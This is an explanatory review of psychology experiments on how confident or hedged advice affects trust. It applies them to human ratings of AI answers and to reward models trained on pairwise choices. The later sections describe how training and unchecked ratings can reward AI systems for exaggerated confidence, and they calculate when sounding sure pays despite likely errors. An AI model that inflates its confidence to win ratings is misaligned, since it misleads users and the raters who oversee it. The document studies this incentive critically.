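Juanchich and colleagues also review a result from Løhre and Teigen, who asked participants in 2016 how certain a speaker should be before advising a patient to take a new treatment. The average threshold was 60% when the certainty was impersonal ("It is X% certain") and about 69% when it was personal ("I am X% certain"). So a speaker who uses the first person may have to claim more certainty to have the same effect.

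Woo compared "I am X% confident" with "There is an X% chance" on two kinds of question. Some participants judged whether historical events happened before or after a given year, which is a matter of knowledge. Others judged whether a city's temperature on a future date would be above or below a given figure, which is partly a matter of chance. Woo expected people to prefer the "confident" wording for the historical events and the "chance" wording for the temperatures.

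In the first experiment the wording made no difference, but participants couldn't reliably remember which advisor had used which words. Woo then gave the advisors names and photographs. On the dates, participants rated the "confident" advisor's competence at 4.2 out of 7 and the "chance" advisor's at 3.6. On the temperatures, the ratings were 4.1 and 4.3. The overall pattern fitted the prediction, but neither gap was significant by itself, and Woo found only limited support across five experiments. If two advisors state the same percentage, it seems to matter little whether they present it as their own confidence or as a chance.

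This suggests that the advisors in the 2018 studies were hurt by saying they were not sure without giving a figure for how unsure they were, not by the word "I" itself.

### Uncertainty in messages to the public

Gaertig and Simmons cite work by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the projections included 90% confidence intervals. They also cite van der Bles and others, who found no loss of trust in a scientific source that gave a numerical range.

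People react differently to doubts about the evidence behind a number. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies with 6,489 people in the UK. In the first, in April 2020, every participant read that an estimated 8 of every 100 people in the UK who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. One group read nothing more, while two others also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because there was too little data. The later studies added messages that called the evidence high-quality.

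Across the studies, people who were told the evidence was of low or uncertain quality trusted the figure less and used it less in their decisions, whether or not they were given a reason for the label. Calling the evidence high-quality did not raise trust significantly above that of the group told nothing about quality. Schneider and colleagues' first study had enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting a small effect, so the drop in trust could be reliable without being large.

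The COVID-19 study by Gaertig and Simmons is a useful comparison because it also concerned deaths from the disease and took place only three months later. Telling people that a model gave a 95% chance of between 140,000 and 158,000 deaths made them follow its forecast slightly more. Telling people that experts disagreed about a death rate made them trust it less. An interval implies that someone knows enough to put limits on the error. "I'm not sure" is more like the warning about expert disagreement, which gives the reader no such limits.

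### Questions that have a known answer

Most of these experiments asked about future events, such as who will win a game. Nobody can know the outcome, so an advisor who claims certainty is overclaiming, and one who says 57% sounds well informed. Gaertig and Simmons note that all of their events were inherently uncertain. But many of the questions people ask AI systems have answers that someone already knows. If an advisor says that the Suez Canal opened "between 1860 and 1880", or that there is a 57% chance it opened in 1869, most listeners will conclude that the advisor doesn't know. Gruning and Krueger argue that confidence is a poor guide to expertise where feedback is noisy, late or hard to get, so listeners have more reason to expect a sure answer when the question has a known answer.

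Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) tested the objection in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty from chance. On the day of a game in the 2023 NBA basketball finals, they asked 199 participants to evaluate people who had given the total points for a game. Some had watched the previous game and were reporting its score, while others were predicting that night's score. In both cases the answers varied in precision, from exactly 203 points to a range of 140 to 260.

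Participants thought better of people who gave narrower answers about the past game, but for the upcoming game they preferred a moderate range to either an exact figure or a very wide range. This supports the objection, but the exact answer of 203 was the true score of the past game, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer a precise wrong answer to an honest range.

How people judge uncertain advice seems to depend on whether they think the answer is knowable. In another experiment, Rude and colleagues showed 700 participants a stock's past performance, plotted either as absolute changes, which make a stock look more predictable, or as relative changes, which make it look more random. Participants then evaluated five job candidates whose forecasts of the stock's price varied in precision, from exactly $575 to a range of $495 to $655. Those who had seen the relative changes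 favored wider ranges, although both groups judged forecasts of the same stock.

Palmeira and Heath found that reflective people prefer moderately confident advisors, but this preference has a similar limit. It appeared both when they evaluated one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, but it disappeared when the situation made certainty reasonable. A question with a well-known answer is probably such a situation. If so, hiring more reflective raters would do more to protect hedged forecasts from low ratings than to protect hedged factual answers.

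This objection has limits, however. In Gaertig and Simmons's survey study, the researchers had already counted the 100 people's answers, so every question had a known answer. Adding an interval still raised the advisor's share of choices by about six points, one of the largest gains in the 12 studies. Participants had no reason to think the advisor had seen the count. Listeners may therefore be considering whether a competent advisor would know the exact answer, rather than whether an answer exists. People might expect an AI system to know when the Suez Canal opened, but not how long a particular builder will take to repair a roof.

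The objection also doesn't explain the penalty for "I am not sure". Participants in the 2018 studies marked advisors down for saying it about games whose outcomes nobody could be sure of. On a factual question, the phrase is a better reason for doubt because an unsure speaker is more likely to be wrong, so the penalty would presumably be at least as large. A listener is right to rely less on such an answer, but a rater who scores it below a confident wrong answer is penalizing the speaker for an accurate warning.

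An AI system could try to avoid the penalty by replacing "I'm not sure" with "it is uncertain". That would be honest about tomorrow's weather or an open scientific question. It would be false about the Suez Canal, because the date is not in doubt, and it would mislead the reader by suggesting that there is nothing definite to find. "I'm not sure" lets the reader know that the date is worth looking up.

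## Experiments in which the advisor's errors are revealed

Psychologists have told people how sure an advisor was, then shown them the advisor's errors. Confident advisors usually lose more credibility than unsure ones, but only when people notice the error and connect it to a claim of confidence. For example, if an advisor wrongly says that the Suez Canal opened in 1896, the mistake may seem more forgivable if the advisor said "I'm not sure" than if the advisor sounded certain.

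### Witnesses who make a mistake

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments from Tenney and her colleagues' *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure of their testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness made an error, claiming that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

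Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony did not contain the error, but less credible when it did. A prosecution witness who made the error but had admitted being uncertain was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no error.

In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first, participants believed the confident witness. They switched to the unconfident one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. These mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants seem to have taken them as evidence about the witnesses.

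It is sensible to lose more trust in a witness after a confident mistake than after an unsure one. Suppose half of all witnesses are careful and half are careless, and both kinds claim to be sure equally often. Careful witnesses are right 95% of the time when they claim to be sure and 60% of the time when they don't. For careless witnesses the figures are 60% and 50%. If a witness who claimed to be sure turns out to be wrong, the odds that the witness is careful are 5 to 40, so the probability falls from 50% to about 11%. If an unsure witness turns out to be wrong, the odds are 40 to 50, so the probability falls only to about 44%.

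Tenney and her colleagues concluded that people who can see a speaker's record reward calibration more than confidence, a claim they call the calibration hypothesis. In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney added two experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom the participants believed. They argued that people make a "presumption of calibration", meaning that they assume a speaker's confidence is a valid sign of being right until they get evidence about whether it is.

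An experiment must reveal the speaker's errors to distinguish the presumption of calibration from the confidence heuristic, because both predict that the more confident speaker will be more persuasive when nobody knows the speakers' records. According to Sah and colleagues, the heuristic is a shortcut that people may keep using even when they have information about accuracy, whereas the presumption is provisional and people should drop it once the record contradicts it.

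People also seem to care whether the speaker had good reason to be sure. In the 2008 work, a confident witness who had made a mistake regained credibility when the mistake turned out to be justified. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) gives the example of a witness who confidently names the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. Its first experiment supported the earlier result. In its second, confident speakers lost trust when they were right by luck, like a witness who names the right passenger without having been able to see his face. Readers of an AI answer usually cannot see what it is based on, and so cannot tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

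Judging calibration also takes effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), by Tenney and colleagues, reports four experiments comparing adults with five- and six-year-olds. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes the method. Two witnesses to an accident were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only when right. Both then made further statements confidently, and participants chose whom to believe. Adults chose the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy. Young children, and adults under a mental load, chose the one who had always been confident. Raters who work quickly or divide their attention may behave more like the adults under a mental load.

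### Advisors whose accuracy is plain to see

The witness experiments used invented cases in which participants had nothing to gain by choosing well. Sah and colleagues tested the calibration hypothesis with the weight-guessing task, in which better estimates earned participants more lottery tickets. Their first experiment had 184 participants, over 90% of them students. Each participant got advice from one of four fictional advisors, who was either 95% or 30% confident and either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. The wrong advisors' estimates were off by two to four ten-pound bands.

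To test whether the advisor's earlier behavior still mattered, the researchers then had participants judge five more photographs. This time every advisor gave the right answer without saying how sure they were, and participants did not see the true weights. At the end, participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor", and the average rating was the advisor's credibility score.

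The second experiment had 377 participants and only five photographs. One group of 120 got free feedback on the advisor's accuracy, as in the first experiment, so its results are a direct check on the earlier ones.

| Advisor | Credibility, Experiment 1 | Credibility, Experiment 2 with free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
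| Sure and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Sounding sure hurt advisors who were wrong by about 0.6 points in both experiments. It helped advisors who were right by 0.33 points in the first experiment, but the 0.14-point gain in the second was not significant. When errors are revealed, then, advisors gain from sounding sure only if they are right often enough to make up for the larger penalty.

These results support the calibration hypothesis, but accuracy mattered more than calibration. In the first experiment, the two well-calibrated advisors (sure and right, unsure and wrong) averaged 3.42 and the two poorly calibrated ones 2.95, a gap of about half a point. The gap between right and wrong advisors was 1.3 points. Participants much preferred an unsure advisor who was repeatedly right to an unsure advisor who was repeatedly wrong, even though the second was better calibrated. Sah and colleagues suggest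 that some participants may have attributed the unsure advisor's success to luck, which would explain why, in the first experiment, unsure advisors who were right scored slightly lower than sure ones who were right.

In the first experiment, participants moved 84% of the way toward the advice of advisors who were right and 54% of the way toward the advice of those who were wrong. The advisors' stated confidence did not significantly affect these figures, either alone or in combination with accuracy. Participants thought worst of the advisor who was sure and wrong, but they did not follow that advisor significantly less than the one who was unsure and wrong.

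Surprisingly, people moved halfway toward an advisor who was always wrong. One reason may be that they had heard that the advisor had seen a full-body picture. Another is that the study's version of the weight of advice ignored the direction of the move, so a participant who moved away from the advice would also count as persuaded. This matters most for the wrong advisors, since participants might want to move away from their advice.

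### Advisors whose accuracy is hidden or costs something to learn

The rest of the second experiment more closely resembles the situation of someone rating an AI answer. In it, 131 participants got no information about their advisor's accuracy, and another 126 could buy it. Before each photograph, this second group could spend one lottery ticket to learn whether the advisor had been right. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The feedback came after their final estimate, so it could only help with later photographs.

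The table gives the averages for all three groups. Sah and colleagues report the weight of advice by confidence and by accuracy, not for each of the four advisors separately. A dash marks a comparison for which the difference was not significant and they give no averages.

| Measure | Feedback | Sure advisors | Unsure advisors | Right advisors | Wrong advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Free | 3.40 | 3.62 | 4.34 | 2.69 |
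| Credibility | None | 3.54 | 3.20 | 3.34 | 3.40 |
| Credibility | For sale | – | – | 3.35 | 3.06 |
| Weight of advice | Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Weight of advice | None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Weight of advice | For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | – | – |

Without feedback, people could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, and rated the accuracy of both at 3.2 on average. They relied on confidence instead, moving 93% of the way toward the advice of confident advisors and 60% of the way toward that of unconfident ones. The researchers had made confidence unrelated to accuracy, so this is a clear case of the confidence heuristic.

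When feedback was for sale, only 44% of participants bought any, and participants overall accepted 22% of the offers. They bought more when the advisor sounded unsure. Out of five chances, participants with an unsure advisor bought feedback 1.58 times on average, and those with a sure advisor bought it 0.63 times. In the first group, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% in the second. Whether the advisor was right made no difference to the number of purchases.

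This is reasonable if the advisor's confidence is honest, because there is little point in paying to check someone who is right 95% of the time. But participants had no evidence that it was honest, and they relied heavily on the advisors they didn't check. Those who bought no feedback moved 83% of the way toward sure advisors and 42% of the way toward unsure ones. Those who bought some moved 67% of the way toward sure advisors and 68% of the way toward unsure ones. Feedback may not have caused the whole difference, because participants chose whether to buy it and the buyers may have been more careful people.

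People who rate AI answers give up time to check them, rather than lottery tickets. If they too check confident answers less, they will find a larger share of the errors in hedged answers than in confident ones, even when both contain the same number of errors. A hedge would then lower an answer's rating in two ways, by making the answer seem less expert and by prompting the rater to look for mistakes.

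#### Ratings and influence

The credibility rating and the weight of advice each account for only about 19% of the variation in the other in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.44) and 4% in the second (0.20). This matters because a rater's score resembles the credibility rating more than the weight of advice.

When participants could buy feedback, their credibility ratings depended on the advisor's accuracy, but the advisor's influence on their estimates depended on the advisor's confidence. Participants were also more cautious in their ratings than in their estimates. They gave a confident advisor with a proven record a credibility score of 4.41 and a confident advisor with no known record 3.54, yet they moved their estimates about as far toward the second advisor's (89% of the way) as toward the first's (84%).

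Sah and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Their measure of influence may be less reliable than the average of six ratings. Ratings may capture what people consciously think, while estimates also reflect influences they don't notice. Or credibility and influence may be distinct, with different causes. Whichever is correct, ratings from people who cannot check the answers probably understate how strongly a confident tone affects what people do. Even so, the ratings without feedback favored confident advisors by about a third of a point.

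#### Why feedback did not help in the stock-market experiments

The students in Price and Stone's study also saw how each stock turned out, yet they still preferred the overconfident financial advisor. Sah and colleagues think this was partly because the students had no money at stake and made no forecasts of their own, which gave them less reason to pay attention. The overconfident advisor's forecasts were also only about 15 percentage points more extreme than the other advisor's, while the advisors in Sah and colleagues' study differed by 65 points.

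The third reason is that the overconfident advisor looked better on 18 of the 24 stocks and worse on only six. Both advisors always predicted the same direction, and they were right about those 18. If a stock rose, an advisor who had given it an 80% chance of rising looked better than one who had said 65%. A student who kept count of which advisor had come closer would therefore have chosen the overconfident one, even with complete feedback.

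Sah and colleagues' own design is at the other extreme, with an advisor who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row. Overconfidence is much easier to catch in that advisor than in one who is usually right and somewhat too sure. An AI system that answers most questions correctly is more like the advisor who is usually right.

### How confident people escape the penalty

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain the penalty for confident errors as part of what makes communication work. Listeners risk being misled, so they need a reason to believe what they hear. On this account, a speaker who sounds sure gives them one by committing to the message and accepting a penalty, perhaps to her reputation, if it proves unreliable. *Speaker trustworthiness* reports one of their findings, that wrong speakers are penalized more when people had believed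 them because of their confidence than when people had believed them for another reason, such as past accuracy.

The penalty for an error depends on how firmly the speaker committed to the claim. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, examine how the way a speaker conveys a message affects commitment. Unlike someone who states a claim outright, someone who only hints at it can later deny having meant it.

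The account also requires that listeners can penalize the speaker for confident errors. A reader who catches a colleague in one can stop trusting that colleague. A rater who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can lower that answer's score, but can't trust the model less afterward.

#### Claims and posture

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, tried to explain why only some studies had found a penalty for overconfidence. Three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) had found none. According to Tenney and colleagues, those studies either measured overconfidence in groups working together or had people display it through tone of voice and posture. Group members gave confident people higher status at first. Even after learning how well everyone had actually done, they did not give overconfident people lower status than people who had judged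 themselves accurately.

Tenney and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how the speakers expressed confidence. The eyewitnesses had stated theirs in words, while the people in the group studies had mostly shown it in their manner. Someone who spoke loudly can deny having meant anything by it, but someone who said "I'm certain" can't. Tenney and colleagues called this the plausible deniability hypothesis.

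In the first experiment, 444 online participants chose one of two candidates as their partner for a test of reading emotions from faces. Their chance of winning $50 depended partly on the partner's score. In one condition, participants read that one candidate thought he had done better than the vast majority on a practice round, and that the other thought he had probably scored below average. In the other condition, they watched videos in which the candidates talked only about things like where they came from, but one spread his arms over the neighboring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other looked down and spoke softly. Participants rated both candidates from 1 to 6, learned that both had scored below average, and rated them again.

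| Candidate | Rating before the score | Rating after the score |
|---|---|---|
| Said he had done very well | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Said he had probably done badly | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Looked confident | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| Looked timid | 3.07 | 2.45 |

Before the scores appeared, 68% of participants in the written condition and 69% in the video condition chose the confident candidate. Afterward, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one. The results were similar with women as the candidates, and again with 256 students, some of whom met the candidates in person.

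The confident candidates' ratings fell in both conditions, by 1.59 points for the man who had boasted and 1.30 for the man who had only looked confident. The cautious candidates differed more. The man who had said he probably did badly lost nothing, presumably because he had been right about himself, while the man who had only looked timid lost 0.62. About two thirds of the difference between the two conditions therefore came from the protection that an explicit warning gave the cautious candidate. An honest hedge can help an advisor when the truth comes out, but it has to be stated in words.

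Tenney and colleagues tested deniability directly in a third experiment, in which both candidates responded to their poor scores by claiming they had never been confident. Participants found this claim much more believable from the man who had only looked confident (3.63 out of 6) than from the one who had said he was confident (2.33).

In a fourth experiment, all participants watched the same silent behavior, in which one man nodded as he tapped answers on a tablet and another hesitated. Some believed the men were taking the emotion test, and others believed they were rating products. After the poor scores appeared, 63% of the participants who thought the men had been rating products still chose the confident one. Among those who thought the men had been taking the test, the preference disappeared, and 53% chose the cautious one. Participants could therefore hold nonverbal confidence against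 a candidate if they could tie it to the task he had failed.

In the fifth experiment, 302 students played managers and watched two employees each recommend two business decisions. The confident advisor seemed sure about both decisions and the cautious one about only one, and each turned out to be right about one and wrong about the other. Among students who heard the recommendations and read how sure each advisor was, the share who thought the confident advisor was better at the job fell from 71% to 42% after they learned the outcomes. Among those who watched with the sound off, and so couldn't connect the confident advisor's manner to a particular decision, it fell only from 73% to 56%.

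A flat answer such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1896" falls somewhere between the two. It doesn't mention confidence, but anyone can check it, so by this reasoning a reader who finds the error should penalize it. The polish of an AI answer, such as its fluency and orderly layout, is more like posture. It can make the whole answer seem competent without being tied to any one statement, and it may still do so after a reader finds a mistake.

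### Learning about an advisor without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people who get no feedback judge advisors by how often the advisors agree with them, and give more weight to agreement on questions where they feel sure. They call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If someone is 95% sure of an answer, an advisor who disagrees is probably wrong, but if they are only 55% sure, disagreement is only weak evidence that the advisor is wrong.

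In the first experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each judgment, one of four advisors agreed or disagreed, saying either "I'm sure" or "I think", and the participant could then revise the answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. In each pair, one was well calibrated and never said "I'm sure" when wrong, while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy. All four said "I'm sure" equally often. Only half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

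Participants rated accurate and well-calibrated advisors higher and followed their advice more. These effects did not differ reliably between participants who got feedback and those who did not. Without feedback, the differences in ratings fell just short of statistical significance, but the differences in how much participants followed the advice were significant.

Some arithmetic shows how this is possible. If a judge is right with probability a and an advisor is independently right with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

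chance of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. On questions where the judge is right 95% of the time, the rates are 77% and 59%, an 18-point difference, so agreement is much more informative on questions where the judge is sure. If the judge is only guessing, both rates are 50%, and agreement doesn't help the judge tell which advisor is better.

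Sah and colleagues' participants learned nothing about their advisors without feedback, possibly because they had only five photographs, which showed just heads and shoulders, and each saw only one advisor. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants made hundreds of judgments, were usually right, and could compare four advisors.

#### Advisors who share the judge's mistakes

The formula assumes that the judge and the advisor make mistakes independently. People who read the same news or share biases often make the same mistakes, and then their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with 46 new participants, varied the advisors' accuracy and agreement separately. One advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, and usually repeated the participant's mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only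 60% of the time, because they usually disagreed when the participant was wrong. For the other two advisors, accuracy and agreement were equal, at 80% for one advisor and 60% for the other.

Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy had no significant effect on the ratings. Accurate advisors did have somewhat more influence on participants' estimates, but agreement mattered more. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but participants still favored advisors who agreed with them over equally accurate ones who did not.

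The third experiment tested the role of the participant's own confidence. Its three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. When participants were right, one advisor agreed more often if the participant felt sure, one agreed more often if the participant felt unsure, and one agreed at the same rate regardless. Participants with feedback gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed more often when they were unsure. This advisor also told them the most that they didn't already believe. Participants without feedback gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed more often when they were sure. They rated this advisor significantly higher than the one who agreed at a steady rate, but not significantly higher than the one who agreed more often when they were unsure, so this result is weaker than the second experiment's.

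Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated networks of agents who learned whom to trust in this way. Some agents began biased toward one answer and others toward the other. When agents rarely got feedback and chose their advisors by trust, they came to prefer advisors who shared their bias, and the biases persisted. When they got regular feedback or chose advisors at random, the biases faded.

The second experiment suggests a problem with ratings of AI answers that is separate from tone. A rater who wrongly believes that the canal opened in 1896 is likely to mark down the correct answer, 1869, whether or not it is hedged, and to have a higher opinion of a system that repeats the mistake.

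## Experiments on advisors, and what they predict for AI answers

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided how sure each advisor would sound. Outside the laboratory, advisors decide for themselves, and many earn more when people choose their advice. Several experiments have let advisors choose how sure to sound. Training moves an AI system's tone toward whatever raters prefer, so some of the same pressures apply, although the system does not pick its tone the way a salesperson does.

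### Advisors who sell their advice

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three studies in which advisors tried to sell their advice. Moore presented the work at a conference in 2009. That year, Ariely (2009), in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, and a *New Scientist* report, reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, described how the market for advice worked.

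Volunteers earned money for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Advisors divided 100% among weight ranges, for example 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each of the ranges next to it. A surer advisor might put all 100% on 170–179. Before buying, the guessers saw only each advisor's percentages, such as "70, 15, 15" or "100", and not the weights they belonged to.

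More confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start. Over the rounds, advisors gave increasingly precise answers, but the answers did not become more accurate. In later rounds, guessers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

That last result seems to conflict with the weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues, in which known errors badly hurt confident advisors. The results probably differ because the confident, inaccurate advisor in those experiments was wrong five times in a row, while Moore's advisors were real people with ordinary track records.

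#### What competition adds

The escalation disappeared when guessers dealt with a single advisor and chose only whether to buy. The published paper also reports that competing for customers made advisors more overconfident. They were still overconfident when each was paired with a single customer, and overconfidence helped them sell in both cases.

Moore told the conference that buying from the most confident advisor often makes sense, because people tend to give narrower answers about subjects they know well. In the third study, advisors varied in quality, so the better ones could honestly sound surer than the rest. Radzevick and Moore found that competition still drove overconfidence. AI systems competing for raters' approval also differ in skill, so competition may make them overconfident too.

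*Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) describes the same process among politicians as a "confidence arms race". If every candidate ends up expressing complete confidence, voters can no longer use it to tell them apart. The paper also describes an experiment by Tenney, Logg and Moore in which observers bet on how two groups would do on a math quiz. The observers knew that researchers had assigned people to high or low confidence at random, but they still bet on the confident group. The groups did about equally well. Warning people that a confident manner carries no information may therefore do little to stop them from relying on it.

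### Why picking a winner rewards exaggeration

Exaggeration can benefit an advisor even when the judge knows the truth. Steve LeCompte summarizes a 2007 theoretical paper in which Lichtendahl and Winkler argued that forecasters who compete with each other do best by stating extreme probabilities.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that the chance of rain is 70%, but one says 70% and the other says 100%. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better. The honest forecaster's average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while the one who exaggerates averages 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

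If a judge picks the better forecast each day, the exaggerator wins 70% of the comparisons despite having the worse average score. It rains on seven days in ten, and on those days 100% is closer than 70%. Price and Stone's students saw a similar pattern, with the overconfident stock advisor coming out ahead on 18 of 24 stocks.

Forecasters also have no reason to stop raising their forecasts before they reach 100%. If one says 70%, the other can win on rainy days by saying 71%, and the first can then say 72%. Once both say 100%, neither gains by lowering the forecast, because a forecaster who says 99% wins only on dry days, which are three in ten.

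A reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward exaggeration. A 70–30 split puts the exaggerator's answers ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, under the standard formula for turning choices into scores. Recording how much better the winner was would fix the problem in this example. The exaggerator loses by 0.51 on a dry day and wins by only 0.09 on a rainy day, so adding up the margins favors the honest forecaster. Early RLHF developers collected graded preferences that could have captured some of this information, but then reduced them to wins and losses.

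### Advisors who keep exaggerating

Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, studied how advisors adjust their confidence when a client can see their record. A client looked for a coin in a black or a white urn and chose one of two advisors to follow. Both advisors then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares equalled the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each advisor answered on a ten-step scale, from certainly black to certainly white, and everyone saw both answers and then the contents of the chosen urn.

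About 120 people played an advisor against a computer-controlled rival and client. Because the researchers knew what the grid showed, they could measure how far each answer went beyond the evidence. Participants were strongly overconfident on average. Their overconfidence was somewhat higher in rounds when the client had chosen the rival, and highest when they had been outperforming the rival but the client ignored them. The same pattern appeared when 48 people played all three roles.

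In a model by Bayarri and DeGroot, which assumes that clients reward confidence only when it proves justified, exaggerating confidence is close to the best strategy for an advisor who is being ignored. Such an advisor has little to lose from a confident mistake and something to gain from a confident success. An advisor whom the client already trusts should be cautious. Participants varied a good deal, though, and about a third tended to do the opposite, sounding surer when the client had chosen them.

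A model in a blind comparison is in the same position as the ignored advisor. It has no reputation with the rater to lose, and a confident error loses it only one comparison.

Money cannot fully explain the participants' overconfidence. Those online got a bonus each time the client chose them, but about half of the 120 participants played in the laboratory or in a brain scanner for a fixed payment.

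Van Zant's *Strategically overconfident (to a fault)* (2022) tested whether punishment would stop advisors from expressing too much confidence. Advisors expressed more overconfidence than people who made the same judgments in private, and they continued to do so after recipients punished them for it. Van Zant attributed this to self-promotion, with advisors deliberately expressing more confidence when others would judge their competence. Gaertig and Simmons cite the work as evidence that some overconfident advice is strategic and does not simply reflect advisors' overconfidence in their own judgment.

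This finding probably carries over to AI systems less well than the others. A person may keep boasting out of habit or vanity after it stops working, but training changes a model directly in response to its scores, so if raters did mark down confident errors, the model should produce fewer of them. *Do we advise as one likes* (2025) suggests that even human advisors' biases may come from learning, over a long time, what the people they advise respond to. If so, the audience is largely the cause, and for AI systems that audience includes the raters.

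### When sounding sure pays

Whether sounding confident helps depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how likely the rater is to find out. The second experiment by Sah and colleagues allows a rough calculation because it measured advisors' credibility on a five-point scale, with and without feedback on their accuracy. Sounding sure raised an advisor's credibility by 0.34 points when nobody learned who was right. With free feedback, it raised credibility by 0.14 points for advisors who were right and lowered it by 0.59 points for those who were wrong.

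Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and d the chance that its correctness is revealed to the rater. The average gain from sounding sure is then

advantage of sounding sure = (1 − d) × 0.34 + d × [0.14p − 0.59(1 − p)]

The first term covers raters who never find out, and the bracket covers those who do. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the break-even point, the chance of being right above which it pays to sound sure:

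break-even p = (0.93d − 0.34) / 0.73d

| Chance that correctness is revealed (d) | Sounding sure pays if the chance of being right is above | Advantage for an answer 90% likely to be right | Advantage at 50% | Advantage at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | +0.07 | −0.23 | −0.44 |
| 75% | 65% | +0.14 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 34% | +0.20 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| 25% | 0% | +0.27 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
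| 0% | 0% | +0.34 | +0.34 | +0.34 |

When every rater learns the truth, an advisor who wants high ratings should sound sure only about answers that are at least 81% likely to be right. Listeners could then use the advisor's confidence to pick out the reliable answers. When half of the raters learn the truth, the advisor can gain by sounding sure about an answer that is more likely wrong than right. When fewer than about 37% do, the advisor gains by sounding sure even about an answer that is certain to be wrong, so the best policy is to sound sure about everything, and listeners learn nothing from the tone.

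Sah and colleagues advise people who suspect they are mistaken to lower their confidence. By this calculation, doing so helps their ratings only if enough of the audience will find out whether they were right.

How often raters learn the truth about AI answers surely depends on the question. A programmer can run code, and a careful rater can look up when the Suez Canal opened. On matters of opinion, often no answer is plainly right, so there is no truth to learn and d is close to zero. In the experiment, people who had to pay for feedback bought it only 22% of the time, well below the 37% line.

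#### When raters choose what to check

The formula assumes that raters check sure and unsure answers equally often, but people who could buy feedback bought it 32% of the time for unsure advisors and only 13% for sure ones. Replacing the single d with these two rates changes the result for the worse.

| | Everyone checks 22% of answers | 13% of sure answers and 32% of unsure answers checked |
|---|---|---|
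| Advantage of sounding sure when right | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Advantage of sounding sure when wrong | 0.14 | 0.26 |

If raters check confident and hedged answers equally often, sounding sure helps right answers more than wrong ones. At the unequal rates, with hedged answers checked more often, it helps wrong answers more than twice as much as right ones. Confident errors usually go unchecked, while correct hedged answers gain credit when a check proves them right. Extra checking therefore exposes mistakes in hedged answers but also restores some of the credit lost by hedging.

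The actual ratings from this group were less lopsided, and Sah and colleagues found no significant difference in credibility between its sure and unsure advisors. Participants who bought no feedback also gave their advisors lower ratings on average (3.07) than people who had no chance to buy it (about 3.4). People who choose not to check may already have little trust in the advisor. So the formula probably overstates the reward for confidence where checking is possible but costly.

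### How far to trust the sum

The numbers come from students rating fictional advisors who were right or wrong five times in a row. A rater who scores AI answers typically sees one answer at a time from each system, with errors scattered among correct answers. One mistake may damage a confident source less than five would. But a rater who learns that an answer is wrong may give it the lowest score whatever its tone, in which case hedging would not help.

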